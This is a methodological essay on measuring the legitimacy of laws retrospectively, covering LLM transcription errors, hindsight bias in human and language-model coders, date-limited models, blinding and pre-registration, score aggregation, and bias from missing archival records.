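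*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) trained its own system on medieval English court rolls because no existing model produced a useful transcription. The system got 21 per cent of words wrong. Having Gemini 3 Pro correct the output cut this to 12 per cent, though it made one case worse. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made the fewest errors of the models it compared, but that every model did worse on obsolete letters than on text in general. Giving the models more historical context in the prompt sometimes increased their errors. Models released since then may make fewer errors.

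A low character error rate (CER) can hide serious mistakes. If a 2,000-character page gives the House vote as 102 to 97 and the model writes 101 to 97, the error rate is only 0.05 per cent, but the vote is wrong. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) studies documents from Uruguay, some of them from investigations into human rights abuses, and warns that models may produce plausible text that is not on the page. This is especially dangerous in a petition, where a model might complete a torn sentence with a complaint common in petitions of the period, and the coder would record an objection that these petitioners never raised.

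Human transcribers make mistakes too, so their transcriptions and the model's need checking against the same standard. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) compared transcriptions of German patents from 1877–1918 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and by student assistants with a corrected transcription of 41 page images. The model made errors mainly on the old long "s" and sometimes on capital letters. In one patent it also left out a priority claim, an omission that a reader of the transcript alone would not notice.

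For now, models are best used to find relevant pages and draft transcriptions, with a person checking every value in the row against the image. Letting a model make the coder's judgements as well would also risk hindsight bias, since its training data probably includes what later generations thought of the law.

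## Keeping later judgement out of the coding

A language model that codes the Indian Removal Act has been trained on accounts of the deaths that followed, and nearly anyone who might code it instead has read about them. Even if coders leave out documents from after a cut-off date, knowledge of later events can still affect their coding. It can also affect the test before the coding, when the researcher picks the laws and the fields, and afterwards, when the researcher turns the evidence into a score.

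### How hindsight gets in

A researcher choosing ten repudiated laws from memory will think of famous ones, and some are famous partly for how they passed. The Enabling Act, which passed with stormtroopers in the hall, is an obvious choice. Almost any rule about procedure would do well on such laws. It is safer to list every apology, condemnation and invalidation within a stated period and draw laws from the list at random.

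Later judgement also affects the choice of fields. Anyone who designs a discounting rule today knows that legislatures elected without the votes of women, Black people or Indigenous people passed many laws that later generations condemned, so who could vote is an obvious field to record. A designer in 1830 might instead have recorded whether members took bribes, or whether the bill exceeded Congress's powers.

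Some fields leave little room for hindsight, such as the House's vote of 102 to 97 to pass the removal bill. Other fields need judgement, such as whether opposition was "sustained" or debate "unhurried", and a coder who knows how a law turned out may judge these differently. Expert ratings made long after the event carry the same risk, because a historian rating how freely a parliament debated in 1890 may be influenced by what she knows of the laws it passed.

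Hindsight enters most directly when a researcher lets software choose the weights that best separate the repudiated laws from the comparison laws. The score then depends on the labels it is supposed to predict, and with enough fields the software will find a pattern by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unrelated fields that have nothing to do with repudiation, and each has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to separate the two groups. The chance that at least one seems to work is 64 per cent:

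1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

### Fischhoff's experiments

The best-known evidence on how much a coder's knowledge matters comes from Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology article. It reports three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read something false.

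Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across four events and several classes of students. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read no result. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. In one class, students who had read no result gave a British victory a 34 per cent probability, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. False reports had the same kind of effect. For example, reporting a Gurkha victory raised the probability students gave it from 21 to 38 per cent.

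Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale, a task closer to what a coder does. Students who believed that the British had won gave an average rating of 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. A coder who knows that a legislature later apologised for a law might likewise give more importance to a short debate or a lone protest.

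In the second experiment, 80 students were told an outcome and asked to answer as if they did not know it. On average, they still gave that outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not seen a result did. This was not a statistically significant improvement on the earlier gap of 10.8 points. In the third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. Telling coders to forget what they know is therefore unlikely to work. Later research has also found that warning people about the bias does little to reduce it.

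Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, repeated the second experiment and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two smaller projects, from 2024 and 2025, found no reliable effect. The wider literature supports a moderate bias. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 65 per cent of people who know the outcome give higher estimates than the average person who does not.

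Hindsight bias can run in either direction. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* measured three parts of it separately. After learning an outcome, participants remembered their earlier expectations as 7.2 points closer to it than they had been, but their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable the outcome had been fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points. A researcher therefore cannot correct for hindsight by adding a standard amount to every repudiated law's score.

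None of these experiments involved laws or legitimacy scores, so their numbers do not apply here. But a researcher could measure the effect by adapting Fischhoff's design. Two groups of coders would receive the same file on an obscure law, and one group would also read a false statement that the legislature later apologised for it. Any difference between the groups' average scores, beyond chance, would come from that statement. The researcher would have to tell the coders afterwards that it was false.

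Learning from an outcome is often reasonable. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four indistinguishable wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, and who properly raises the Gurkhas' chances after hearing that they won another. An apology for a law may likewise be a good reason to re-examine how it passed. In a retrospective test, though, the apology decides which group the law belongs to, so it must not also influence the law's score.

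### Telling a language model to forget

Language models are attractive as coders because they can read thousands of pages cheaply. But Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, three economic historians who train models on old texts, argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a model's knowledge of later events. They compare the model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 who cannot forget that the Second World War followed.

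*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether three models could ignore everything after an earlier date when told to. When asked directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5 per cent of the time. When a later event affected the answer only indirectly, they succeeded 19.2 per cent of the time. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later.

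Scoring a law is more like the Olympics question. A model told that it is 1830 could easily answer as if there had been no apology for Indian removal. But when it judges whether the debate was fair or the opposition serious, knowledge of the deaths that followed could affect its answer without appearing in it.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of hidden influence. Nine models were given 477 questions from forecasting competitions and told to use only what was known before 2023. Some of the events happened before any of the models finished training, and others happened after all of them had. The models should have forecast both kinds equally well if the instruction worked, but they did much better on events they could have read about. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap overall, and 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics.

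The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 had training data from that period and GPT-5.1 did not. They scored each forecast by its squared error, where lower is better and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.136 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.204, even though DeepSeek did slightly worse on events that were in neither model's training data.

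Reading a model's explanation does not reveal whether it used hindsight. When Li and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing, more than 98 per cent of the explanations did not mention anything after the cut-off, yet the forecasts were still too accurate. A researcher who found only facts from 1830 in a model's reasons for a legitimacy score could not conclude that the score was free of hindsight.

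The two studies found different results for models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* these models did far better on the indirect questions, with success rates between 48 and 72 per cent. In Li and colleagues' tests they had larger gaps than other models. One likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. A model can pick the answer that fits 2018 by working out what the pandemic changed, which requires knowledge of the pandemic. It can therefore choose the right answer for the period while still using later knowledge, so the forecasting test is more relevant to scoring laws.

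Prompts also fail in more obvious ways. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models did not write convincingly as people of the past, and that in up to 20 per cent of cases their output mentioned that something was not yet known in 1914. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes a recall-based prompting method to make such cut-offs work better. Models newer than those tested may follow the instruction more closely, but their training data contains no less about old laws. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is the hardest to suppress, and a notorious law has had far more coverage than most forecasting questions.

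### Models trained only on old texts

A more thorough solution is to train a model from scratch on texts from before a cut-off date. Göttlich and colleagues did this for Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, and report that these models reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgements of their periods more reliably than prompted models do. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on English texts from before 1931. *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026) points out that this model was trained on texts from a long period before its cut-off and does not represent the year 1930 in particular.

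In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on books, parliamentary debates and court records up to 1913. They asked several date-limited models about 1,744 historical events, all of which a modern model could identify. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right year and an accurate detail not in the question.

| Model | Cut-off | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
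|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0% |

The last column is only weak evidence against leakage, because a model that recalls 6 per cent of what it should would probably also fail to recall most of what had leaked in. Under a looser standard that did not require the year, talkie recalled 0.9 per cent of later events and TypewriterLM 0.6 per cent.

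Some of the leaks came from wrong dates in library catalogues. For a journal or other series, the catalogue may give the year the series began, so later volumes pass a filter for old texts. An early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a volume of the Journal of the House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789. Legislative journals, which run for centuries under one title, are among the texts a model for scoring laws would most need.

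Levine and colleagues report other leaks. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, and an earlier version could list New Deal laws. Old books may contain modern introductions or footnotes, and modern transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts. After the main training, Levine and colleagues also used a present-day model to judge talkie's answers. They accept that this made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues used present-day models too, but limited TypewriterLM's training answers almost entirely to words from the original historical passage. They warn that modern social values could still have leaked in and that their tests would not detect them.

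Dates and ability also limit how useful these models are. A date-limited model can score only laws passed after its training texts end, and it needs a file of documents to cover the years between. The earliest cut-off in Luo and colleagues' comparison is 1875, so even that model's training texts could include 45 years of argument about the Indian Removal Act. Talkie's cut-off is early enough for Public Law 503, passed in 1942, but the model contains information about the war, which makes its scores for that law doubtful. On a common-sense test where guessing would get 25 per cent, TypewriterLM got 36 per cent and a smaller modern model got 66, so TypewriterLM could easily misinterpret a long debate.

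*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text may be best used for tasks other than writing. On its benchmark of English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, these models did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the correct answers, but commercial models were much better at writing answers. No model was fully convincing. A researcher could therefore ask a date-limited model to choose between fixed codes, such as "complaint of haste" and "no complaint of haste".

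Even with a perfect cut-off, such a model would not be a fair sample of opinion at the time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating one as a person drawn from a historical population, because the surviving record gives a biased picture of everyday speech and marginalised people. This is a serious fault for a discounting rule, since the people a law burdened often left few printed texts.

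A date-limited model may be more useful for measuring hindsight than for scoring laws. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but trained on recent web text. A researcher could give both models the same files on laws from the 1930s. If the twin rated the repudiated laws much lower than talkie did but rated the comparison laws about the same, later knowledge would be a plausible reason. The models' training texts also differ in quality and subject, so the comparison would give only a rough estimate of the effect of hindsight.

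### What blinding and advance registration can do

Human coders cannot be retrained, but a researcher can control what they see. The simplest step is to remove names, places and dates from the file. This works well for obscure laws but badly for famous ones. Many people would still recognise a bill that offered tribes land west of a great river in exchange for their homelands, and a language model would probably recognise it from fewer details. Coders should therefore try to name each law after scoring it, so that the researcher can compare scores for recognised and unrecognised laws.

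Removing dates also removes information that coders need. The file should give the speed of a bill's passage relative to the legislature's usual pace, as in "a tenth of the median time". Some references to the period will have to stay, because a coder who doesn't know that the legislature had no telegraph cannot judge whether distant petitioners had enough notice.

As a further safeguard, three people can divide the work. One finds the documents, another scores them with the names removed, and a third decides from later sources whether the law was repudiated. The scorer and the third person don't see each other's results. But the person who finds the documents still knows which law they concern. Fischhoff found that students who knew an outcome gave more reasons for their answers than students who did not, perhaps because they knew where to look. Similarly, a person who knows of a later apology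 for a law may search longer for protests against it. The researcher can reduce this bias by setting the same sources and number of hours for every law.

Before anyone scores a law, the researcher should also publish a dated plan that states how the laws will be chosen, what coders will record, the weight of each field and what result would count as failure. This *advance registration* stops the researcher from changing the rule once the results are known, and lets readers check any departure from the plan. However, it cannot remove what the designer already knows about history. For example, someone who in 2026 registers a heavy weight for the right to vote already knows a good deal about which laws will score lower because of it.

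If the weights have to come from data, the researcher can fit them on one set of laws and test them on another, preferably from a different country. This guards against patterns that appear in the first set by chance, but the two sets may not be independent. For example, the same change in attitudes to race led several countries to condemn old laws. A rule fitted to one country's past could therefore match the labels in another because the same later judgement produced both sets of labels.

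The strongest safeguard is a trial on laws that nobody has yet labelled as repudiated or not. Coders could score several hundred ordinary statutes before a separate team found out what became of each. Few coders would know the history of a drainage act or licensing law. But repudiation is rare. If one law in 100 were repudiated, a sample of 300 would contain about three, too few for a useful test. Oversampling subjects on which repudiation is common, such as immigration, would help, but choosing those subjects would require hindsight.

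Alternatively, coders could score laws as they pass, deposit the scores and wait for later judgements. Li and colleagues call this kind of test the gold standard for forecasting, but note that it can take years. For laws it could take decades, since 46 years passed between Public Law 503 and the apology of 1988. If a language model does the scoring, the law must also have passed after the model's knowledge ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that this knowledge may extend a few months past the date the developer states, so a law passed after the model's release is safer. The model must also not have access to web search.

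### Combining the evidence into one score

A researcher who has coded every field honestly can still get a misleading result by choosing how to combine the fields afterwards. Suppose a rule gives each law three components between 0 and 1, for the vote, the affected-group franchise and the time allowed. The first law below passed by a large majority after a long debate, but few of the people it burdened could vote. The second was middling on all three components.

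| | Vote | Franchise | Time | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First law | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| Second law | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean adds the components and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, so one low component lowers it more:

(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8)^(1/3) = 0.42

The first law looks more legitimate than the second by the mean, but less legitimate by the geometric mean or the minimum. A researcher who wants the rule to succeed will avoid the mean if the first law is the repudiated one and choose it if the second is. The researcher must therefore choose the formula before knowing which law was repudiated.

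Each formula also involves a judgement about fairness. With a mean, a large majority can make up for the exclusion of the people affected, which is hard to accept if the majority was large because of the exclusion. The minimum prevents this but depends only on the lowest component, so a law scoring 0.1 on all three would tie with the first law in the table. The geometric mean is a compromise, but it is zero whenever any component is zero, so a law would score zero if none of the people it burdened could vote, however carefully the legislature had proceeded.

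Small components also make the geometric mean sensitive to errors. The affected-group franchise for South Africa's Natives Land Act was about 0.003. If a law had that franchise and its other components were 0.9 and 0.8, its geometric mean would be 0.13. If the true franchise were 0.006, the geometric mean would be 0.16, about a quarter higher, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 0.57. A rule that uses the geometric mean should set a floor, such as 0.01, below which differences in the franchise don't count.

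Three ways to measure the majority, two franchise figures and three formulas give 18 possible scores for every law. The registered plan should name one version as the main test, and the researcher should then report all 18. If the repudiated laws score lower than the comparison laws in 16 versions, the choice of version matters little. If they score lower in only three, the result probably depends on that choice, even if the registered version is one of the three.

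### Is exclusion a defect only in hindsight?

All these safeguards deal with *factual hindsight*, the use of facts from after the cut-off date, but not with *normative hindsight*, the use of later moral standards. In 1830, women, nearly all Black Americans and the eastern tribes could not vote for Congress, but most members of that Congress did not regard this as a defect in the laws they passed. A coder who lowers the Indian Removal Act's score for this reason is using a fact from the time, but may be applying a standard that became common only later.

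The objection is more serious than anachronism, because the later standard also helped produce the labels. As people came to believe that everyone deserves an equal say, they extended the vote, and many also came to condemn laws made against people who had lacked it. A rule that marks laws down for exclusion would then match the repudiations because both came from the same change in belief. The match would show that later generations were consistent, but not that exclusion had been a sign of bad laws all along.

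One reply is that some people already held the standard. In 1825 William Thompson published a book in London that argued for women's political rights. In 1829 men without land in Richmond, Virginia, petitioned their state's constitutional convention for the vote, though not for women or Black Virginians. New Jersey had let some women with property vote until 1807. People in 1830 could therefore see exclusion as a defect, and a coder who does so is using an idea that already existed.

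This reply is weaker than it seems, because a historian can find somebody in 1830 who held almost any view. Choosing the dissenters whose ideas later won is a form of hindsight. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians drag "into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and push the rest into the background.

A standard that the lawmakers applied to themselves is harder to dismiss. Americans had justified their independence by saying that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed, and Dulany had argued in 1765 that voters could not protect nonvoters whose interests opposed their own. A coder who asks whether a law of 1830 met that standard holds the lawmakers to a principle they professed, though they would have disagreed about whom it covered.

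Looking for the standards of the time can also change what a coder records. The Cherokee petitioners defended their own government and its treaties with the United States; they did not ask for votes in Congress. By their standard, the defect was that Congress planned their removal without their nation's consent. A field for whether a recognised government of the affected people agreed to a law would capture that objection better than a field for the franchise.

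Defenders of the rule can also accept that the standard is modern and deny that this matters. The rule is meant for use today, so it can draw on the best current account of fair procedure. But they cannot count the rule's agreement with later condemnation as independent support. To limit that problem, the researcher can record why each law was repudiated. The 2009 apology to Native peoples, for example, concerned violence and mistreatment, not their lack of votes. If a later authority condemned a law mainly because the people affected had no say, the researcher should leave that law out of the test, because the label and the score would rest on the same complaint.

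Another check is to compare laws of the same period and subject, to see whether those that burdened people without a vote were more likely to be repudiated. Later generations did not condemn every such law; Britain's 1842 ban on women working underground in mines is one they accepted. If they had condemned them all, the test would show only that they disliked exclusion.

A researcher can also run the test twice, once with the full rule and once with only the defects that lawmakers of the period recognised, such as bribery, lack of notice, or the arrest of members. A historian who has not seen the set of laws should compile the list of defects from rule books and recorded protests of the time. If both versions give the repudiated laws lower scores, normative hindsight cannot explain the whole result. If only the full rule does, its success depends on a later idea of who should have a say.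 That idea may well be right, but the next generation may include people whom today's rule leaves out.

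## How missing records bias the test

Even a coder who ignores all later knowledge can use only the records that survive, and these cover some laws much better than others. If a researcher finds more protests against repudiated laws than against comparison laws, people may have objected more to the repudiated laws, or historians may have looked harder for objections to them. Gaps in the records can also hide a real difference, and how much they distort the results depends on why the records are missing.

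### Three kinds of gap

The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the standard classification of missing data in 1976. Before then, researchers usually assumed that data were missing purely by chance, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018).

Suppose a coder wants to know whether each law met strong dissent, and the only source for each is a file of papers that may not have survived.

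- **Missing completely at random.** Every file has the same chance of surviving. A leaking roof that ruins every tenth box, whatever it contains, comes close to this.
- **Missing at random.** The chance depends on facts the coder has for every law, such as its date, but not on the dissent itself. Older files may survive less often, but among laws of the same year, the file on a bitterly contested law is as likely to survive as any other.
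- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on the dissent even among laws of the same date and kind. For example, clerks may have kept the papers on contested laws and thrown away the rest.

For each law, let Y be 1 if strong dissent existed and 0 if not. Let X stand for the facts known about every law, and let R be 1 if the file survives and 0 if not. Then P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the probability that a file survives, given those facts and whether strong dissent existed.

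| Kind of gap | Condition |
|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(R = 1 \| X, Y) = P(R = 1) |
| Missing at random | P(R = 1 \| X, Y) = P(R = 1 \| X) |
| Missing not at random | P(R = 1 \| X, Y) depends on Y even when X is fixed |

Statisticians use "missing at random" in two senses (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013, *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*). The weaker sense concerns only the gaps in the data at hand, while the stronger covers every pattern of gaps that could have arisen. In an example where nothing happened to be missing, Heitjan said the data were missing at random, but Diggle said they were not, because a value's size affected its chance of being observed. A retrospective test needs the stronger condition, the one that makes estimates approach the true answer as the sample grows.

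The data cannot show whether the condition holds, according to *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021). The values needed to check it are missing. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, therefore want researchers to defend the condition by explaining what caused the gaps. For an old law, that means finding out who kept the papers, who moved them and who had a reason to discard them.

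### Why the gaps in legal history are rarely random

Archival records are biased towards some subjects at every stage. *The Library of Babel Problem* (Lee 2016), a paper on testing theories with archival sources, gives the example of the West Bengal State Archives, where termites have ruined many early colonial files, but the staff seem to have protected files on left-wing activism. Government offices also hold back papers that might embarrass them.

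Lee thinks the most serious bias is in what officials wrote down in the first place. Governments mostly record their own activities, and controversial decisions produce more submissions and appeals than routine ones. He compares this to divorces, which are better recorded than happy marriages. If contested laws leave more records for the same reason, the gaps are not random, because laws that met little dissent are more likely to have no file.

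People with little power left fewer written records. Cirone and Spirling (2021), in *Turning History into Data*, describe "archival silences", where whole groups are missing from the record. Their examples include women and lower castes in the records of Hinduism, and enslaved people shipped across the Atlantic. Many of those groups also had no vote, so evidence of dissent may be scarcest for the laws that a discounting rule is meant to identify.

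Notoriety has the opposite effect because people search harder, as they did in the files on the removal of Japanese Americans. Lee describes a similar case, the Indian Emergency of 1975–77, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended democracy and detained her opponents. The next government set up the Shah Commission to investigate, and its papers are now the largest source on the period in the National Archives of India.

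According to Lee, the commission's purpose was to gather evidence for prosecuting the Emergency's leaders, not to give a complete account. In the state of Madhya Pradesh, one investigator looked at the files on about 450 of 5,620 detentions and submitted notes on 92 irregular ones. Those 92 are now easy to find, but they are not a fair sample of the 5,620. A researcher might also want ordinary Indian laws of those years for comparison, but nobody set up a commission to collect papers on them.

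### When a blank counts as "no dissent"

Suppose strong dissent existed for 60 of 100 repudiated laws and 30 of 100 comparison laws. A researcher who enters "no dissent" wherever no document shows any will count only the documented cases.

| Share of dissent documented (repudiated, comparison) | Repudiated laws | Comparison laws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 90% and 50% | 54 | 15 | 3.6 |
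| 40% and 80% | 24 | 24 | 1.0 |

In the second row, historians have searched harder for protests against the repudiated laws, and the ratio rises from 2 to 3.6. In the third, the people whom the repudiated laws burdened left few papers, and the difference vanishes. The observed ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two documentation rates:

2 × (0.9 / 0.5) = 3.6

2 × (0.4 / 0.8) = 1

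Unequal documentation can also create an apparent difference where none existed. If 30 laws in each group had met dissent, but that dissent was documented for 90 per cent of them in one group and 50 per cent in the other, researchers would find dissent for 27 laws in the first group and 15 in the second.

The distortion looks smaller on the measure that compares every repudiated law with every comparison law. A rule that simply gave laws with strong dissent a lower score would get 0.65 with complete records, about 0.70 in the second row and 0.50 in the third. The increase would be easy to overlook, but the fall to 0.50 would make a useful rule look no better than chance.

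A separate code for missing values removes much of this bias. The coder enters "no dissent" only if the law's file survives, and otherwise marks the value as missing, as with missing court records.

Suppose files survive for 90 of the repudiated laws and 50 of the comparison laws. The coder finds dissent in 54 of the 90 files (60 per cent) and 15 of the 50 (30 per cent), which are the true shares. If files survive for 40 repudiated laws and 80 comparison laws instead, the coder finds dissent in 24 of the 40 and 24 of the 80, so the shares are still 60 and 30 per cent.

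Estimating dissent from the surviving files works only if, within each group, a file's survival is unrelated to dissent. Suppose contested laws produced more records, so that files survive for 21 of the 30 comparison laws with strong dissent but only 28 of the 70 without it. The coder then finds strong dissent in 21 of 49 files, or 43 per cent, when the true share is 30 per cent.

A single event can also leave several fields blank, and *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023) points out that Rubin's definitions do not consider such links. Suppose a law's petitions, committee papers and debate reports each have a 30 per cent chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is under 3 per cent. If all three were kept in one building and would be lost only if it burned down, the chance is 30 per cent. The coder should note which collection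 each missing item belonged to, because having three kinds of evidence gives little protection if all were kept in one building.

### Dropping the laws with gaps

The simplest remedy is to analyse only the laws with complete records. This would only shrink the sample if the gaps were completely random, but missing roll calls are not random. For a typical law among the 3,500 most notable in Clinton and Lapinski's study, the estimated chance of a roll call on final passage was 41 per cent in the House and 24 per cent in the Senate. The chance was much higher for landmark laws. In the Senate, it was also about 7 percentage points higher under divided government, when different parties controlled different branches. Dropping laws without recorded votes would therefore over-represent landmark laws and laws from periods of divided government.

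Repudiated laws are probably more famous on average than comparison laws, because later condemnation attracts attention. They may therefore be more likely to have a recorded vote, even if they passed easily, while obscure laws may have one mainly when the vote was close. This difference could reverse a result, as an invented example shows.

| | Repudiated laws | Comparison laws |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow votes, all laws | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
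| Narrow votes with a roll call | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Lopsided votes with a roll call | 32 of 80 | 9 of 90 |
| Narrow votes among laws with a roll call | 18 of 50 (36%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

The repudiated laws had twice as many narrow votes as the comparison laws, but when the researcher drops the incomplete cases, narrow votes look more common among the comparison laws.

A safer approach, which Cirone and Spirling call subsetting, is to choose a place or period with nearly complete records. One option is US states whose constitutions required a roll call on the final passage of every bill. The result would apply only to those states, but neither a law's fame nor the closeness of the vote would determine whether it was in the sample.

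### Weighting and imputation

Other methods keep all the laws and use the recorded ones to estimate what is missing. *Inverse-probability weighting* gives a recorded law more weight if few laws of its kind have records. Suppose 50 comparison laws date from before 1850 and 50 from after, and the coder has records for 10 of the earlier laws and 40 of the later ones. Strong dissent appears in 5 of the 10 and 8 of the 40. Without weights, 13 of 50 laws, or 26 per cent, met strong dissent. But each recorded early law stands for five laws, and each recorded later one for 1.25:

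(5 × 5 + 8 × 1.25) / 100 = 0.35

The weighted figure of 35 per cent is correct if records are missing at random among laws of the same period. But it depends heavily on a few laws, and miscoding one early law would change it by 5 percentage points. Weighting also fails if a whole class of laws has no records. It cannot recover speeches from the years when the US Senate met behind closed doors, for example.

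*Multiple imputation* fills each blank with a plausible value drawn from a model of the recorded laws. The researcher repeats this to make, say, five complete datasets, runs the test on each and averages the results. Lee suggests the method for archives with many scattered gaps.

The differences between the five results show how much uncertainty the gaps add. Suppose the pairwise measure comes out at 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.70. The average is 0.66 and the variance between the datasets is 0.001. If each result also has a standard error of 0.04, which is a variance of 0.0016, Rubin's formula for the total variance gives:

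0.0016 + (1 + 1/5) × 0.001 = 0.0028

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.053. Filling each blank only once would have hidden the increase from 0.04.

Both methods assume that values are missing at random, and researchers often add extra variables to make the assumption more plausible. Some methodologists advise using every available variable, but Mathur and colleagues show that this can create bias. They find that if a suitable set exists, it is normally enough to use the fully recorded variables that causally affect either the variables under study or whether their values are missing. In their analysis of changes in sexual identity among people in Stockholm, wrongly including income made the estimated effects smaller.

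A law's date is a sensible variable to include, because age affects whether papers survive. The number of modern books about the law is a poor one, because historians write more books where the records survive and also where the dissent was dramatic. If a law has many books but no surviving file, the dissent was probably dramatic, so including the book count would create a link between dissent and missing files that did not exist before. The books were also published after the cut-off date.

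Imputation creates another difficulty for a retrospective test. An imputation model would normally use every variable in the later analysis, including whether a law was repudiated, but using that label to fill in evidence from 1830 would be hindsight leakage. Leaving the label out can make the repudiated laws and the comparison laws look more alike. Suppose half the laws in each group have records, which show strong dissent for 60 per cent of the repudiated laws and 30 per cent of the comparison laws. A model without the label fills the blanks in both groups at the average rate of 45 per cent. The totals become 52.5 and 37.5 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15.

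The label should still be left out. The test measures whether scores based on evidence from the time a law was passed agree with later judgement, so it is safer to understate that agreement than to create it by including the label.

### Searching equally hard for both groups

A fairer search can reduce the bias before the statistical analysis begins. In the example of 60 and 30 laws with strong dissent, a search that found the dissent for half of these laws in each group would count 30 and 15. Both counts would be too low, but the ratio of 2 would be correct.

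Lee recommends choosing a *sampling frame*, a rule set in advance for which files to read, and then reading every file it covers. He compares two ways of studying the Indian Emergency to show how much the rule can matter. A researcher who searched for the Gandhi family and the best-known abuses would find nearly a thousand pages on the suppression of one protest in Delhi, and could easily conclude that repression came from the top.

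Lee instead read the Shah Commission's files on detentions without trial in every state. In Uttar Pradesh only 1,405 of 7,185 detentions were political, and in Bihar only 593 of 2,333. Many of the other detainees were alleged robbers, bootleggers or people who had annoyed local officials. But in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, about two-thirds or more of detentions were political. Lee concludes that the central government's political aims were often secondary to those of local police and state politicians. The commission's files are biased too, but Lee chose the detention files because they gave the total number of detentions as well as the cases that interested the commission's staff.

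For a retrospective test, the sampling frame could be the printed journals, two named newspapers and the petitions in one archive, all from the six months before each law passed. *Approaching historical data collection with causal inference in mind* similarly recommends planning archive visits and considering when and why data are available. Lee also suggests checking an archive's catalogue for odd patterns, such as 57 boxes of education files for one twenty-year period and 4 for the next.

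A researcher who spends the same number of hours on each law may still search some more thoroughly than others, because editors may already have printed and indexed the documents on a notorious law. The researcher will then find more in an hour on that law than in an hour on a drainage act. The researcher may therefore have to run the main test without some real evidence, such as a private letter known only because historians looked for it, but can include that evidence in a second version of the test.

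Two people who search separately can estimate how many protests they both missed. Suppose one finds 30 protests and the other 24, with 18 found by both. The second person found 18 of the first person's 30, or 60 per cent, so the second person's 24 are probably about 60 per cent of the total, making it about 40. Together they found 36, so they probably missed about four. The number missed may be higher if both tended to find the same prominent documents. Doing this for a few laws in each group would show whether the documentation rates differ, but it cannot detect protests that nobody wrote down.

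Histories can fill some gaps, but they introduce another kind of selection. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, warns that social scientists are drawn to historians' accounts that fit their theories. Cirone and Spirling describe one of his examples, in which Barrington Moore, studying how democracies develop, relied on an interpretation of the English Civil War that suited his theory but was already out of favour with historians. If coders use histories to find documents, the registered plan should name the books or give a rule for choosing them, and the coders should check each document themselves.

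### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who does not want to assume anything about the missing values can calculate the lowest and highest results they allow. Suppose 40 of 100 laws have recorded votes, and 10 of those votes were narrow. The true share of narrow votes is 10 per cent if none of the 60 unrecorded votes was narrow, and 70 per cent if all of them were. The width of this range, 60 points, equals the percentage of votes that are missing.

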